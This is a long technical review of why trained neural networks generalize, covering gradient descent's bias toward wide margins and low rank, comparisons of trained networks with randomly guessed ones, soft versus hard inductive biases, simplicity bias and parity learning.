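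Gradient descent approaches the widest-margin direction extremely slowly. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the distance from that direction generally shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why further training can improve a model that already classifies every training example correctly.

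The starting point can still matter in practice because training stops after a finite time. Vardi describes networks related to the squared-weight model in which the starting point strongly affects the solution if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁰. The solution also depends on the training method. Changing one weight at a time in small steps leads to the widest margin under a different measure of distance, one that favours using few inputs.

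The guarantees are weaker for deeper networks. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Once the loss in such a network is low enough, continuous-time training approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Vardi notes that this point need not even be a local maximum of the margin. The theorem generally does not cover networks with skip connections, which are common in practice.

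In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021) proved that training one kind of two-layer network reaches the maximum possible margin. The proof requires that the initial weights are small, that a flat boundary can separate the data, and that every example has a mirror image in the data with the opposite label. Without that symmetry, adding just three data points can lead training to a boundary with a narrower margin than the network could achieve. The theorem is strong evidence that a non-linear network can have a bias toward the maximum margin, but a poor basis for assuming that networks generally do.

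*A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) examines which solutions remain stable when training uses small random batches. For two-layer networks, Chang and Khanna compare solutions that memorize each example with a separate unit and solutions that use the same features for many examples. In their analysis, shared features make a solution more stable, so stochastic gradient descent is less likely to settle on memorization. This result may link flat solutions to simple ones, though the theory describes training only very near a solution and the network example uses artificial data.

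### Learning one component at a time

The squared-weight model also helps explain why some networks seem to learn simple structure first. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) studies linear models in which each weight is the Nth power of a trained value, where N is the depth. Their loss has only one best solution, so the order of learning is easy to see. At depth 1, all the weights cover the same fraction of the remaining distance in a given time. At depth 2 or more, weights with larger final values develop first.

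Suppose two weights at depth 2 have final values of 4 and 1 and both start at 0.0001. When the first reaches 2, half its final value, the second has reached only about 0.0014. If the first weight were enough to fit the training data, training would stop with the second still close to zero. The order in which weights are learned can therefore lead to a preference for sparse solutions when many exact solutions exist.

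The same equation describes a deep linear network, which computes a product of matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and its rank is the number of patterns with nonzero strength. When the weights start small, the strongest pattern develops first and the others follow in order of strength, so the matrix has approximately rank one, then rank two, and so on.

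Distinct learning stages are much easier to achieve in deeper models. If two final values differ by 10 per cent, the bounds of Gissin and colleagues imply that a depth-2 model must start below about 10⁻¹⁰ of the smaller value for the larger to be 90 per cent complete before the smaller is 10 per cent complete. A depth-3 model can start at about 10⁻⁷. Depth-2 models therefore show distinct stages mainly when the final values are far apart or the starting value is tiny.

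The proof assumes a convenient loss and specially chosen initial weights, but experiments found similar stages in models for which there is no full proof. A more ambitious conjecture was that training from small initial weights minimizes the sum of a matrix's singular values. Vardi reports that later researchers refuted it, and that the behaviour looks more like a step-by-step search for low rank. The result also does not extend to all non-linear networks. In some small two-layer ReLU networks, continuous-time training with squared error does not favour low rank.

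### Starting from random labels

If ordinary training favours good solutions only from certain starting points, a bad starting point should lead it to a bad solution. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) tested this on image networks in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels at random and gave every copy a random label. After a network had learned these labels, they trained it on the original images with their correct labels.

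The table shows the ResNet18 network's average accuracy on new images from the CIFAR-10 collection over five runs. The weight penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Augmentation means training on randomly cropped and flipped images, and momentum adds part of each step to the next.

| Addition to plain training | Ordinary random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---:|---:|
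| None | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

With plain training, the networks labelled every training image correctly from both starting points, but their accuracy on new images differed by almost 29 percentage points. Plain training can therefore reach bad solutions that fit the correct labels perfectly. This is even stronger evidence against the restriction account than the earlier random-label experiment, which showed that networks can fit useless labels.

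Plain training from the bad start also moved the parameters by only about 0.21 of their final size, compared with 0.95 from an ordinary start. It seems to have stopped at a nearby solution, much as direct training does in the two-weight example.

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization (deliberate measures such as the weight penalty and augmentation) matters far more than researchers had thought. The table supports this for bad starts. From an ordinary start, though, plain training reached 84.8 per cent, so its implicit bias already accounted for much of the performance.

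The result for momentum also complicates Liu and colleagues' conclusion, because momentum doesn't penalize complicated solutions. At the setting they used, it makes movement in a consistent direction about ten times as large for the same step size, so the recovery may come partly from larger effective steps. They note that using a very large step size for a few steps might let plain training escape, and they kept to standard step sizes to avoid this.

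In the two-weight model, a penalty can remove the influence of a bad start. From (0.001, 0.5), training u without a penalty ends near (0, 2). If 0.01(u₁² + u₂²) is added to the loss, the penalty keeps the output near (0, 2) slightly below the target, and the remaining error favours w₁, whose input is twice as large. w₁ therefore grows slowly and replaces w₂, until the weights reach about (0.998, 0). Any start with w₁ above zero leads to the same place. Unlike the factor 4wᵢ or the Barrett–Dherin correction, the penalty continues to push the weights when the training error is zero.

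Random changes to the labels can have a similar effect. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports an experiment on a network that had again been trained on random labels first, and that started with no training error but only 48 per cent accuracy on new images. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent would have left this network unchanged, because both its gradient and its noise vanish when every example fits exactly. Adding fresh noise to the labels during training kept the parameters changing, and the network came within 1 per cent of the accuracy that ordinary training reached from a random start.

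## Trained networks compared with networks found by random guessing

The starting point and the training method affect which solution gradient descent reaches, but a network's architecture (the arrangement of its units and connections) may favour some solutions before training begins. These influences are hard to separate in a gradient step, which depends on both the error and the architecture. Researchers can separate them with guess-and-check, which does not use gradients. They draw weights at random until a network fits the training data, then test that network on new data. If guessed networks do as well as trained ones, the architecture accounts for most of the generalization.

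Guess-and-check resembles evolution more closely than ordinary training does, because variants arise without regard to the error and a separate step selects among them. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, describe an imaginary population in which each creature has a fixed response to every number from 0 to 18. One number comes up each day, and only creatures that respond with the same number survive. If every possible set of responses is equally common at the start, only 1 in 19 of the creatures that survive three days will survive a new number on the fourth, which is no better than chance. The survivors do better only if simple rules, such as "repeat the number", were unusually common at the start.

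### The volume hypothesis and the cost of guessing

The volume hypothesis is that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well have much more volume than those that generalize badly. "Volume" here means probability under the distribution from which researchers draw the weights.

If the hypothesis is true, guess-and-check will usually find a good network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the same name for the claim that relative volume is the main influence, apart from the loss, on which networks gradient descent produces. This second claim could be false even if the first is true, and gradient descent could succeed for a different reason. In the two-weight model, for example, gradient descent from a given start always reaches the same exact solution, however much volume lies around the others.

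Guessing is feasible only for small problems. If a random network labelled images by coin toss, one network in 65,536 would fit 16 images from two classes, and one in 4.3 billion would fit 32. With ten equally likely classes, 30 images would take about 10³⁰ guesses. Real networks don't label images this way, but the number of guesses needed still rises exponentially with the number of images.

Some earlier evidence came from changing the training method. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training an image network with 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods. The network generalized much better than a linear model with every method, which suggests that no single method was responsible.

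### A disagreement about starting weights

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested the hypothesis by guess-and-check. They drew each weight of LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to tell apart two classes of image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or from CIFAR-10, using 2 to 32 training images. The guessed networks were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. For larger training sets, they used searches that improve the weights by trial and error. Accuracy was again similar, but these searches don't sample networks in proportion to volume.

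According to the slides for the paper *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, after correcting for the overall size of the weights. Without this matching, the trained networks would have done much better, because most guessed networks had higher losses. The comparison therefore excluded any advantage gradient descent gains by reaching lower losses.

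Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced most of the agreement between trained and guessed networks to the starting weights. They used each method to find 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, the trained networks averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and the guessed ones 82.8 per cent. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, the trained networks averaged 96.3 per cent, while the average for the guessed ones hardly changed.

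The size of the weights affects training but not guessing. In a ReLU network like the ones compared here, multiplying one layer's weights by ten multiplies the outputs by ten and leaves the predicted classes the same. During training, however, large outputs make the loss tiny as soon as the network classifies the images correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, so training nearly stops while some images are still close to the boundary between classes.

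Peleg and Hein found that trained networks were more accurate than guessed networks with equal loss. They stopped training well-initialized networks after one pass through the data, when their losses were in the same range as those of guessed networks. This result counts against the view that gradient descent only finds fits with lower losses and that the architecture determines how well networks with a given loss generalize.

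They also started training from guessed networks that already fitted the data. Nearly all improved, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained from an ordinary start. These starts reduced final accuracy much less than the random-label starts of Liu and colleagues, perhaps because the guessed networks had not first learned thousands of wrong labels. The results are strong evidence that stochastic gradient descent adds a bias of its own, at least when training data are very scarce.

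### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of LeNet and two other kinds of image network, with at most 32 training images. Making the layers wider improved the trained networks but left the guessed ones about the same. The chance that a random network fitted the data also stayed constant. Margins grew with width in the trained networks, but only slightly in the guessed ones.

Adding layers, by contrast, always made guessed networks less accurate, and trained ones either became less accurate or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the drop to the architecture, since it also appeared in networks found without gradient descent. They don't conclude that depth is harmful in general, because deep networks do well when data are plentiful.

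The narrowest network could also generalize well after training on 400 images, so it can represent a suitable solution. With only a few images, stochastic gradient descent didn't find one.

### Why random weights favour narrow networks

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that guessed networks generalize well under certain conditions. Their main theorem covers networks in which each weight is equally likely to take any of a fixed number of values, including zero. It assumes that some narrower network, the "teacher", labels every input correctly.

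The proof depends on redundancy. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can have any values because the unit has no effect on the output. A hypothetical network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 1,100 weights, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. It copies a teacher with three hidden units if 30 incoming weights and three outgoing ones have the right values and the other 97 outgoing weights are zero. The remaining 970 weights can have any value, so a random network computes the teacher's function with a probability of at least 3⁻¹³⁰. For a teacher with 50 hidden units, the same argument gives a lower bound of only 3⁻⁶⁰⁰.

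These probabilities are tiny, but they determine how much data is enough. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the teacher's function. With probability at least 1 − δ, a guessed network has an error rate below ε if the number of training examples exceeds:

[−log p + 3 log(2/δ)] / ε

For the three-unit teacher, about 1,540 examples are enough for 90 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence. A standard bound that counts all 1,100 weights would require about 12,100. Fewer examples are enough because guess-and-check needs about 1/p guesses on average to find the teacher's function, so it has relatively few chances to find a wrong function that fits by luck. Here 1/p is still about 10⁶², which is far too many guesses to run in practice.

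The theorem also implies that as data accumulate, bad networks become an exponentially smaller share of the networks that fit the data. But nobody knows how narrow a teacher network could be for real images. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would match the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, on the large ImageNet collection only if a teacher with about 159,000 parameters existed. This seems possible, but they could not check whether such a teacher exists.

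The theorem doesn't conflict with Peleg and Hein's results, because it guarantees almost nothing with 16 examples and doesn't rule out gradient descent doing better than guessing. The bias toward narrow networks also depends on how the engineer writes the model. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with programs written as binary strings. If everything after an "end" marker has no effect, many strings encode the same short program, so a random string is more likely to produce a short program than a long one. This bias disappears if each program has only one permitted string.

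### A case where guessing provably fails

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. The task is to recover a hidden low-rank matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries. The model is a product of matrices. Its depth is the number of matrices, and its width is their inner dimension. In the experiments, the hidden matrix had 25 entries and rank one, and the model was fitted to 15 sums.

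They proved that guess-and-check gets worse as the width grows, until it is no better than ignoring the data. In a very wide model, each entry of the product is a sum of many small random terms, and the entries become practically independent. Fitting the 15 sums provides no information about the rest of the matrix. In some of these cases, gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers the matrix, so the training method is necessary there.

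Greater depth helps guess-and-check find models that generalize. A random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many such matrices compounds the difference until one direction dominates, so the product is nearly always close to rank one. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, the probability that guess-and-check finds a model that fits the training data but generalizes badly shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/depth.

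The second theorem requires the hidden matrix to have rank one, and depth favours rank one. For a hidden matrix of higher rank, this preference could presumably be a handicap. The two theorems also use different distributions of weights, and the theorem on width fixes in advance how closely a model must fit.

The result on width is compatible with Buzaglo and colleagues' finding that random wide networks can learn from narrow teachers, because their guarantee also weakens with width. If the example network had 1,000 hidden units instead of 100, it would need about 11,400 training examples instead of 1,540. Alexander and colleagues increase the width while keeping the amount of data fixed, and under those conditions the guarantee would eventually become useless.

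### What changes with more data

Guess-and-check cannot be used directly on larger datasets, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated its results by another method in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They wanted to reconcile Peleg and Hein's findings with those of Yang and colleagues, who had used larger datasets and found that typical networks with low training loss often generalized as well as trained ones.

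The method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, takes a random walk through the possible weights. Each time the walk visits a combination of training and test accuracy, the algorithm makes further visits to it less likely. Eventually the walk visits all the combinations about equally often. The combinations whose visits the algorithm had to reduce most are the ones that the most weight settings produce.

Pakman and colleagues applied this to three networks, each with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights restricted to −1 or 1. The networks learned ten classes from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The table gives the results for the simplest network. "Guessing" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training image. The last column is the share of guessing's test errors that full-batch training avoids.

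| Dataset | Training images | Guessing | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Errors avoided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 42% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 50% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 54% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 38% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 28% |

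Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The gaps in accuracy between gradient descent and random guessing mostly support this, but they must shrink somewhat as both methods approach 100 per cent. Measured by errors avoided, gradient descent's advantage grew on MNIST and shrank on Fashion-MNIST between 30 and 600 images for all three networks. When gradient descent used small random batches, the gap in accuracy also widened between 300 and 600 images in three of six comparisons.

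Gradient descent still outperformed random guessing in every case at 600 images. It is too early to assume that the gap closes with more data, since 600 images is only 1 per cent of the MNIST training set and networks with two-valued weights may not behave like ordinary ones. Extending the method will take a long time, because the longest run took 645 hours.

The studies also disagree about how a network's size affects guessing:

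| Study | Effect of greater width | Effect of greater depth |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Better | Not reported |
| Peleg and Hein | About the same | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Slightly better in five of six cases | Mixed |

Part of the first disagreement comes from the measure used. Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths at equal loss, and Peleg and Hein showed that another reasonable correction for the size of the weights reverses the trend they found. The rest may reflect differences in task, weight distribution and amount of data. For now, any claim about whether the architecture favours good solutions has to specify these details.

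### The preference of untrained networks for simple functions

Researchers can also study random networks without first selecting those that fit a dataset. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues did this for functions that give a yes-or-no answer to each combination of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 combinations and therefore 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports that random ReLU networks in that study produced simple functions far more often than complex ones. The probabilities of the functions followed the same kind of bound as those of RNA shapes.

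This preference could explain generalization if real data tend to follow simple rules. But the 2018 study could not weaken the preference much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by increasing the spread of the random weights from 1 to 8 in ten-layer networks whose units apply the smooth function tanh. At the larger spread, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the networks produce more irregular functions.

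The researchers trained these networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. When the correct function was simple, networks with the weaker preference did much worse than those with the stronger preference. They typically learned functions more complex than the correct one, while the others typically learned simpler ones. When the correct function was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. A learner that chose uniformly among all functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance.

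Even with the weaker preference, random networks produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as they would have if all functions were equally likely. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If a function with 20 more bits is 2²⁰ times less likely to be produced, complex functions as a group are as common as simple ones. If it is only 2¹⁰ times less likely, the complex group is about a thousand times as common. Networks with a spread of 1 were close to the first case, and those with a spread of 8 were closer to the second. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), also reports that extra layers weaken the preference further in networks with a large spread.

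The experiment doesn't completely separate architecture from training, because a larger spread also changes where gradient descent starts. Peleg and Hein's results show how much the starting point can matter. However, Mingard and colleagues could accurately predict which functions training would reach, based on how often random networks produced each function and how well that function fitted the data. This supports their view that the bias of untrained networks toward certain functions explains much of the result, at least for such small problems.

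Ebtekar and colleagues think a preference for short programs might explain generalization more broadly, and cite the theorem on narrow networks as one possible mechanism. They leave open whether the preference extends to all short programs and what it implies for practical training methods.

### Guessing from a trained starting point

Guessing becomes feasible in very large networks if the guesses start from weights that gradient descent has already trained. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random changes to the weights of language models already trained on large amounts of text. Across models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, random changes improved performance on a given task more often in larger models. Most of these changes helped with some tasks and harmed others.

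They then tried 5,000 random changes to one model, kept the 50 best and had those 50 models vote on each answer. In tests on several models, this method mostly matched or outperformed standard methods of further training that used the same amount of computation. The comparison somewhat favours guessing, because some of the models trained by standard methods gave only one answer instead of voting. Part of the improvement came from better formatting of answers.

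A smaller experiment suggests that the useful variants came from training on several kinds of data. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue different kinds of curves, such as straight lines and waves, and then changed its weights at random. The changes produced many plausible continuations, including good ones for a straight line. In an untrained network, changes of the same size had almost no effect on the shape of the curve. In a network trained only on straight lines, they did not help, because the network already predicted lines almost perfectly.

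Earlier training had made useful variants more common, much as past selection did in the gene-network simulations. So the success of guessing near trained weights isn't evidence that the architecture alone favours good solutions.

### What "implicit bias of gradient descent" can name

The term "implicit bias of gradient descent" should refer to the difference between trained and guessed networks that have the same architecture and training data and draw their weights from the same distribution. Good generalization without an explicit penalty is not enough to establish this bias. In Peleg and Hein's test with 16 digits, a learner with no preference would be right half the time. Guessed networks were right 82.8 per cent of the time, and trained networks 96.3 per cent. The architecture and the distribution of weights therefore accounted for 32.8 of the points above chance, and stochastic gradient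 descent for the other 13.5.

Even this narrower bias depends on the size of the starting weights. When they were too large, gradient descent added only 0.8 points. The effects of architecture and gradient descent are also not always additive. Greater width improved trained networks but not guessed ones, so the gain required both.

Guess-and-check avoids Salazar-Ciudad's objection to isotropic variation as a baseline, because researchers can actually sample the networks they use for comparison. But this is possible only for small problems. Nobody has measured how much of the bias comes from gradient descent in large networks that start from random weights and learn from millions of examples.

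## Hard limits and soft preferences in model design

A network's architecture and training usually give it preferences as a side effect. Engineers can also deliberately build in a preference, often as a hard limit that leaves the model unable to represent solutions they consider unlikely. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that hard limits are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. Wilson recommends combining a model that can represent almost anything with a soft inductive bias, a newer name for Mitchell's preference bias.

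### Three polynomials

Suppose an engineer fits a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, to some measurements and has to decide how many terms to include. A second-order polynomial stops at x², so it cannot follow a wave with several peaks, however many measurements there are. A 15th-order polynomial can, but with few measurements it may swing wildly between them. Wilson's alternative keeps all 15 orders and adds a penalty that grows with the order:

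loss = error on the data + Σⱼ λⱼwⱼ², where λⱼ rises with j

If a straight line fits the data, training settles on it because a line has no higher-order terms to penalize. If a line fits badly, training uses higher-order terms wherever they reduce the error by more than they increase the penalty.

The penalty matters less as data accumulate. In the simplest case, each of n examples adds (w − w*)² to the error, where w* is the value of a coefficient that fits best. The total, n(w − w*)² + λw², is smallest at:

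w = w* × n/(n + λ)

If λ is 50, ten examples bring the coefficient to 17 per cent of w*, and a thousand bring it to 95 per cent. Using a second-order polynomial is equivalent to setting an infinite λ on every term above x², so those coefficients stay at zero however much data there is.

Wilson compared the three models on data from a second-order polynomial, a 15th-order polynomial and a cosine wave, using 10 to 100 training points and repeating each fit 100 times. The 15th-order model with growing penalties did at least as well as the other two on every problem at every sample size.

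This works only if the penalty on each coefficient grows with the order of its term. Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook used polynomials to show that a standard method of choosing between models favours an intermediate order. Wilson attributes that result to treating all the coefficients alike.

When higher-order terms are penalized more heavily, even a 150th-order polynomial can fit pure noise perfectly and still fit a sensible curve to structured data. This resembles the 2017 experiment in which neural networks fitted random labels but generalized well when trained on true ones. Wilson concludes that such behaviour is neither mysterious nor unique to neural networks.

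### A guarantee that depends on prior probability

Classical guarantees of generalization get weaker as a model becomes able to fit more kinds of data, so they have little to offer very flexible models. Wilson relies on a different bound, which is also decades old. Before seeing the data, someone assigns each possible solution h a prior probability P(h), and these probabilities add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every solution satisfies:

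R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

R̂(h) is the solution's average error on n training examples, and R(h) is its expected error on new examples from the same source. Δ is the range of possible errors, which is 1 if each answer is scored as either right or wrong.

For one solution chosen in advance, the chance that its training error is more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2nt²/Δ²). The proof gives each solution its own margin t, chosen to make this bound equal P(h)δ. The chances for all the solutions then add up to at most δ, however many solutions there are.

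Suppose a model can represent a favoured group of 2²⁰ solutions (about a million) and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ others. A hard limit divides the prior equally within the favoured group and gives the others nothing. A soft preference gives half the prior to the favoured group and spreads the other half over the rest. With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the bound allows these gaps between training error and true error, in percentage points:

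| Prior | Favoured solution | Any other solution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hard limit | 2.90 | No guarantee |
| Soft preference | 2.96 | 58.9 |
| No preference | 58.9 | 58.9 |

Keeping the other solutions available widens the gap by only 0.06 points. A gap of 58.9 points is useless because random guessing between two classes gives an error of 50 per cent. But with ten million examples, the gap for a disfavoured solution under the soft preference falls to 1.9 points, so enough data can make even that solution trustworthy.

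The bound assumes that errors have a limited range, that the training examples are independent, and that the prior P(h) does not depend on them. It also assumes that the solutions can be listed one by one, which is true of any network on a computer because computers store weights with finite precision. The bound still holds if the prior is wrong or the training method does not use it, but a badly chosen prior makes the guarantee weaker.

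For neural networks, Wilson uses a prior that favours solutions with short descriptions, and estimates a network's description length from the size of its compressed file. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this formula gives a gap of about 24 points even for a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes. Wilson reports that in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues used a related kind of bound to guarantee an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

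### Built-in and preferred symmetry

Engineers often expect a problem to have a symmetry. For example, turning a pendulum's starting position around the vertical axis should turn its path by the same amount. An equivariant network has such a symmetry built in, so turning the input always turns the output. But even a light wind breaks the pendulum's symmetry, and the network cannot represent the wind's effect.

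Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, turned this limit into a preference. Each layer of their network is a sum, A + B, in which A must obey the symmetry and B is unconstrained. Training penalizes changes to the weights in inverse proportion to their prior variance, which was 100,000 for A and 1 for B in the main experiments. The network can still break the symmetry, but a change that does so is penalized about 100,000 times as heavily as an equally large change that respects it.

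They compared this design with an equivariant network and an unrestricted one on two physics problems, including a double pendulum, with ten runs of each. When the symmetry was exact, the soft version did as well as the equivariant network. When the symmetry was only approximate, the soft version did better than both, probably because A learned the symmetrical part and B had to learn only the deviations. When the engineers had assumed the wrong symmetry, the soft version did as well as the unrestricted network. These results are good evidence for Wilson's view, though they come from small simulated problems.

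A built-in symmetry still has the advantage of holding exactly, even for inputs unlike the training data. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that training an unrestricted network on rotated copies of the data raised its performance to that of an equivariant network, but never made it exactly symmetrical. When the training data covered only some of the rotations, scaling up closed neither the performance gap nor the symmetry gap.

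Hard limits in a design can also hold only approximately in practice. Convolutional networks, a common type of image network, are designed so that shifting the image shifts the output equally. Wilson notes that errors from sampling the image on a coarse grid break this symmetry slightly. Vision transformers have no such limit, yet after training they can follow the symmetry more closely than convolutional networks do.

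### A simple feature that hides the others

A soft preference can be so strong that it looks like a hard limit. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features could each identify an example's class. In one dataset, one of the 50 features was linear, with positive values for one class and negative values for the other. The other 49 were "5-slab" features, whose values fell into five separate bands that alternated between the classes. A classifier needs only one threshold to use the linear feature but four to use a 5-slab feature.

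To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the features' values among the examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the other 49, which were just as informative, made practically no difference. Similarly, when images joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with 0 always paired with a car and 1 with a truck, the networks relied on the digit alone.

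The networks still relied on the simple linear feature when it was less informative than the slab features. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy, while the slab features still allowed 100 per cent. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs solved the problem.

The networks could have learned the solutions they missed. Shah and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent quickly learns features with five or seven slabs. The networks ignored these features because a simpler one was present, so an engineer can make the solution reachable by removing the simple feature from the training data. Gradient methods may still fail to learn features with a very large number of slabs, since they fail on similar patterns.

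When every feature is perfectly informative, the order of learning could explain the result. The network learns the linear feature first, and the gradient then becomes too small for it to learn much else. This explanation works less well for the noisy feature, because the remaining mistakes should keep producing a gradient.

The experiments also limit what one can infer from the proof that gradient descent approaches the widest margin in linear models, because the networks found a boundary with a narrower margin than one using all the features would have had. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) strengthens the finding by rigorously defining the preference for simplicity in networks with one hidden layer.

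### Learning a different preference

Engineers can also change the preference itself. Each unit in a network applies an activation function to its combined input, and the common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for better activation functions by learning them from data. They represented each function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve results on examples held back from training.

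They measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples. The value of extra complexity depended strongly on the task:

| Task | Effect of learned activation functions |
|---|---|
| Choosing an image's class | Very little improvement |
| Predicting the class number of the same images | Clear improvement, with more complex solutions |
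| Classifying rows in 16 tables of data | Closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees |
| Arithmetic-like tasks on which networks generalize late | Could remove the delay |

For image classification, an activation function that started as ReLU ended up very similar to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. ReLU's bias toward simple functions therefore seems well suited to that task. Tabular data is different because a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. But the best level of complexity varied between tables, and simple solutions worked best for some.

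ReLU networks can also approximate the more complex functions, but training could reach them only after the network's design changed. The comparison is slightly unfair because the learned activation functions received extra tuning for each dataset. But on tabular data, a standard smooth activation function with one adjustable scale also closed the gap with decision trees, so a full search for a new function was not always necessary.

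### Parity

The parity of a string of binary digits (bits) is odd if it contains an odd number of 1s and even otherwise. In a common test, only some of the bits count toward the parity, and the learner has to find out which. With 50 bits, there are about 10¹⁵ possible selections.

When the task is to compute the parity of certain bits, selecting nearly all the right bits works no better than guessing. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 matches the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 only when bit 3 is 0, which is half the time. Gradient descent therefore has little to guide it towards the right selection.

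Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can represent parity but rarely learn it. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers built transformers that compute parity but found that training had trouble reaching such solutions. Near some of the key parameter values, the loss oscillates strongly. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) adds that some constructions use design choices that standard gradient training cannot use. A proof that some transformer can compute parity therefore doesn't show that a trainable one can.

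Tensor networks, which combine small arrays of numbers in a tree, provide the clearest evidence that parity is slow to learn rather than impossible. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines these networks. They can represent parity exactly, and a path of falling loss leads from the starting point towards the solution. But gradient descent cannot learn parities in general in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. If each extra bit doubled the steps, for instance, 20 more bits would require about a million times as many.

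For transformers, the step size η might make some functions impossible to learn rather than just slow to learn. *A Sharper Picture* links functions like parity to high curvature, or sharpness, and gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. If the parity solutions are sharp enough, an ordinary step size would exclude them, and a smaller one would allow them.

A change in training can also help. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) studies transformers that work through a problem in steps. If +1 and −1 stand for the two values of a bit, parity is the product of the relevant bits. The transformer can multiply two earlier results at a time, so eight relevant bits take three rounds, which leave four results, then two, then one. It only has to find the right pairs, rather than all the relevant bits at once. The proofs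 cover both learning from rewards and learning from worked examples, though for parity they assume a simplified transformer that initially gives all positions equal attention.

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with plain fully connected networks on parities of a few bits. The transformers' strong preference for simplicity helped them learn from noisy data. But when the data also contained a shortcut, meaning a simpler feature that helps predict the answer, the same preference often kept them from minimizing the loss on the complex features.

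### Whether simplicity explains generalization

If a preference for simple solutions can help or harm, its existence alone cannot explain why networks generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this argument more generally. Classical theory proves that a learner generalizes reliably if it chooses from a simple class of solutions, meaning one with a limited ability to fit arbitrary labels. Newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual solution that training finds, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem linking this kind of simplicity to generalization.

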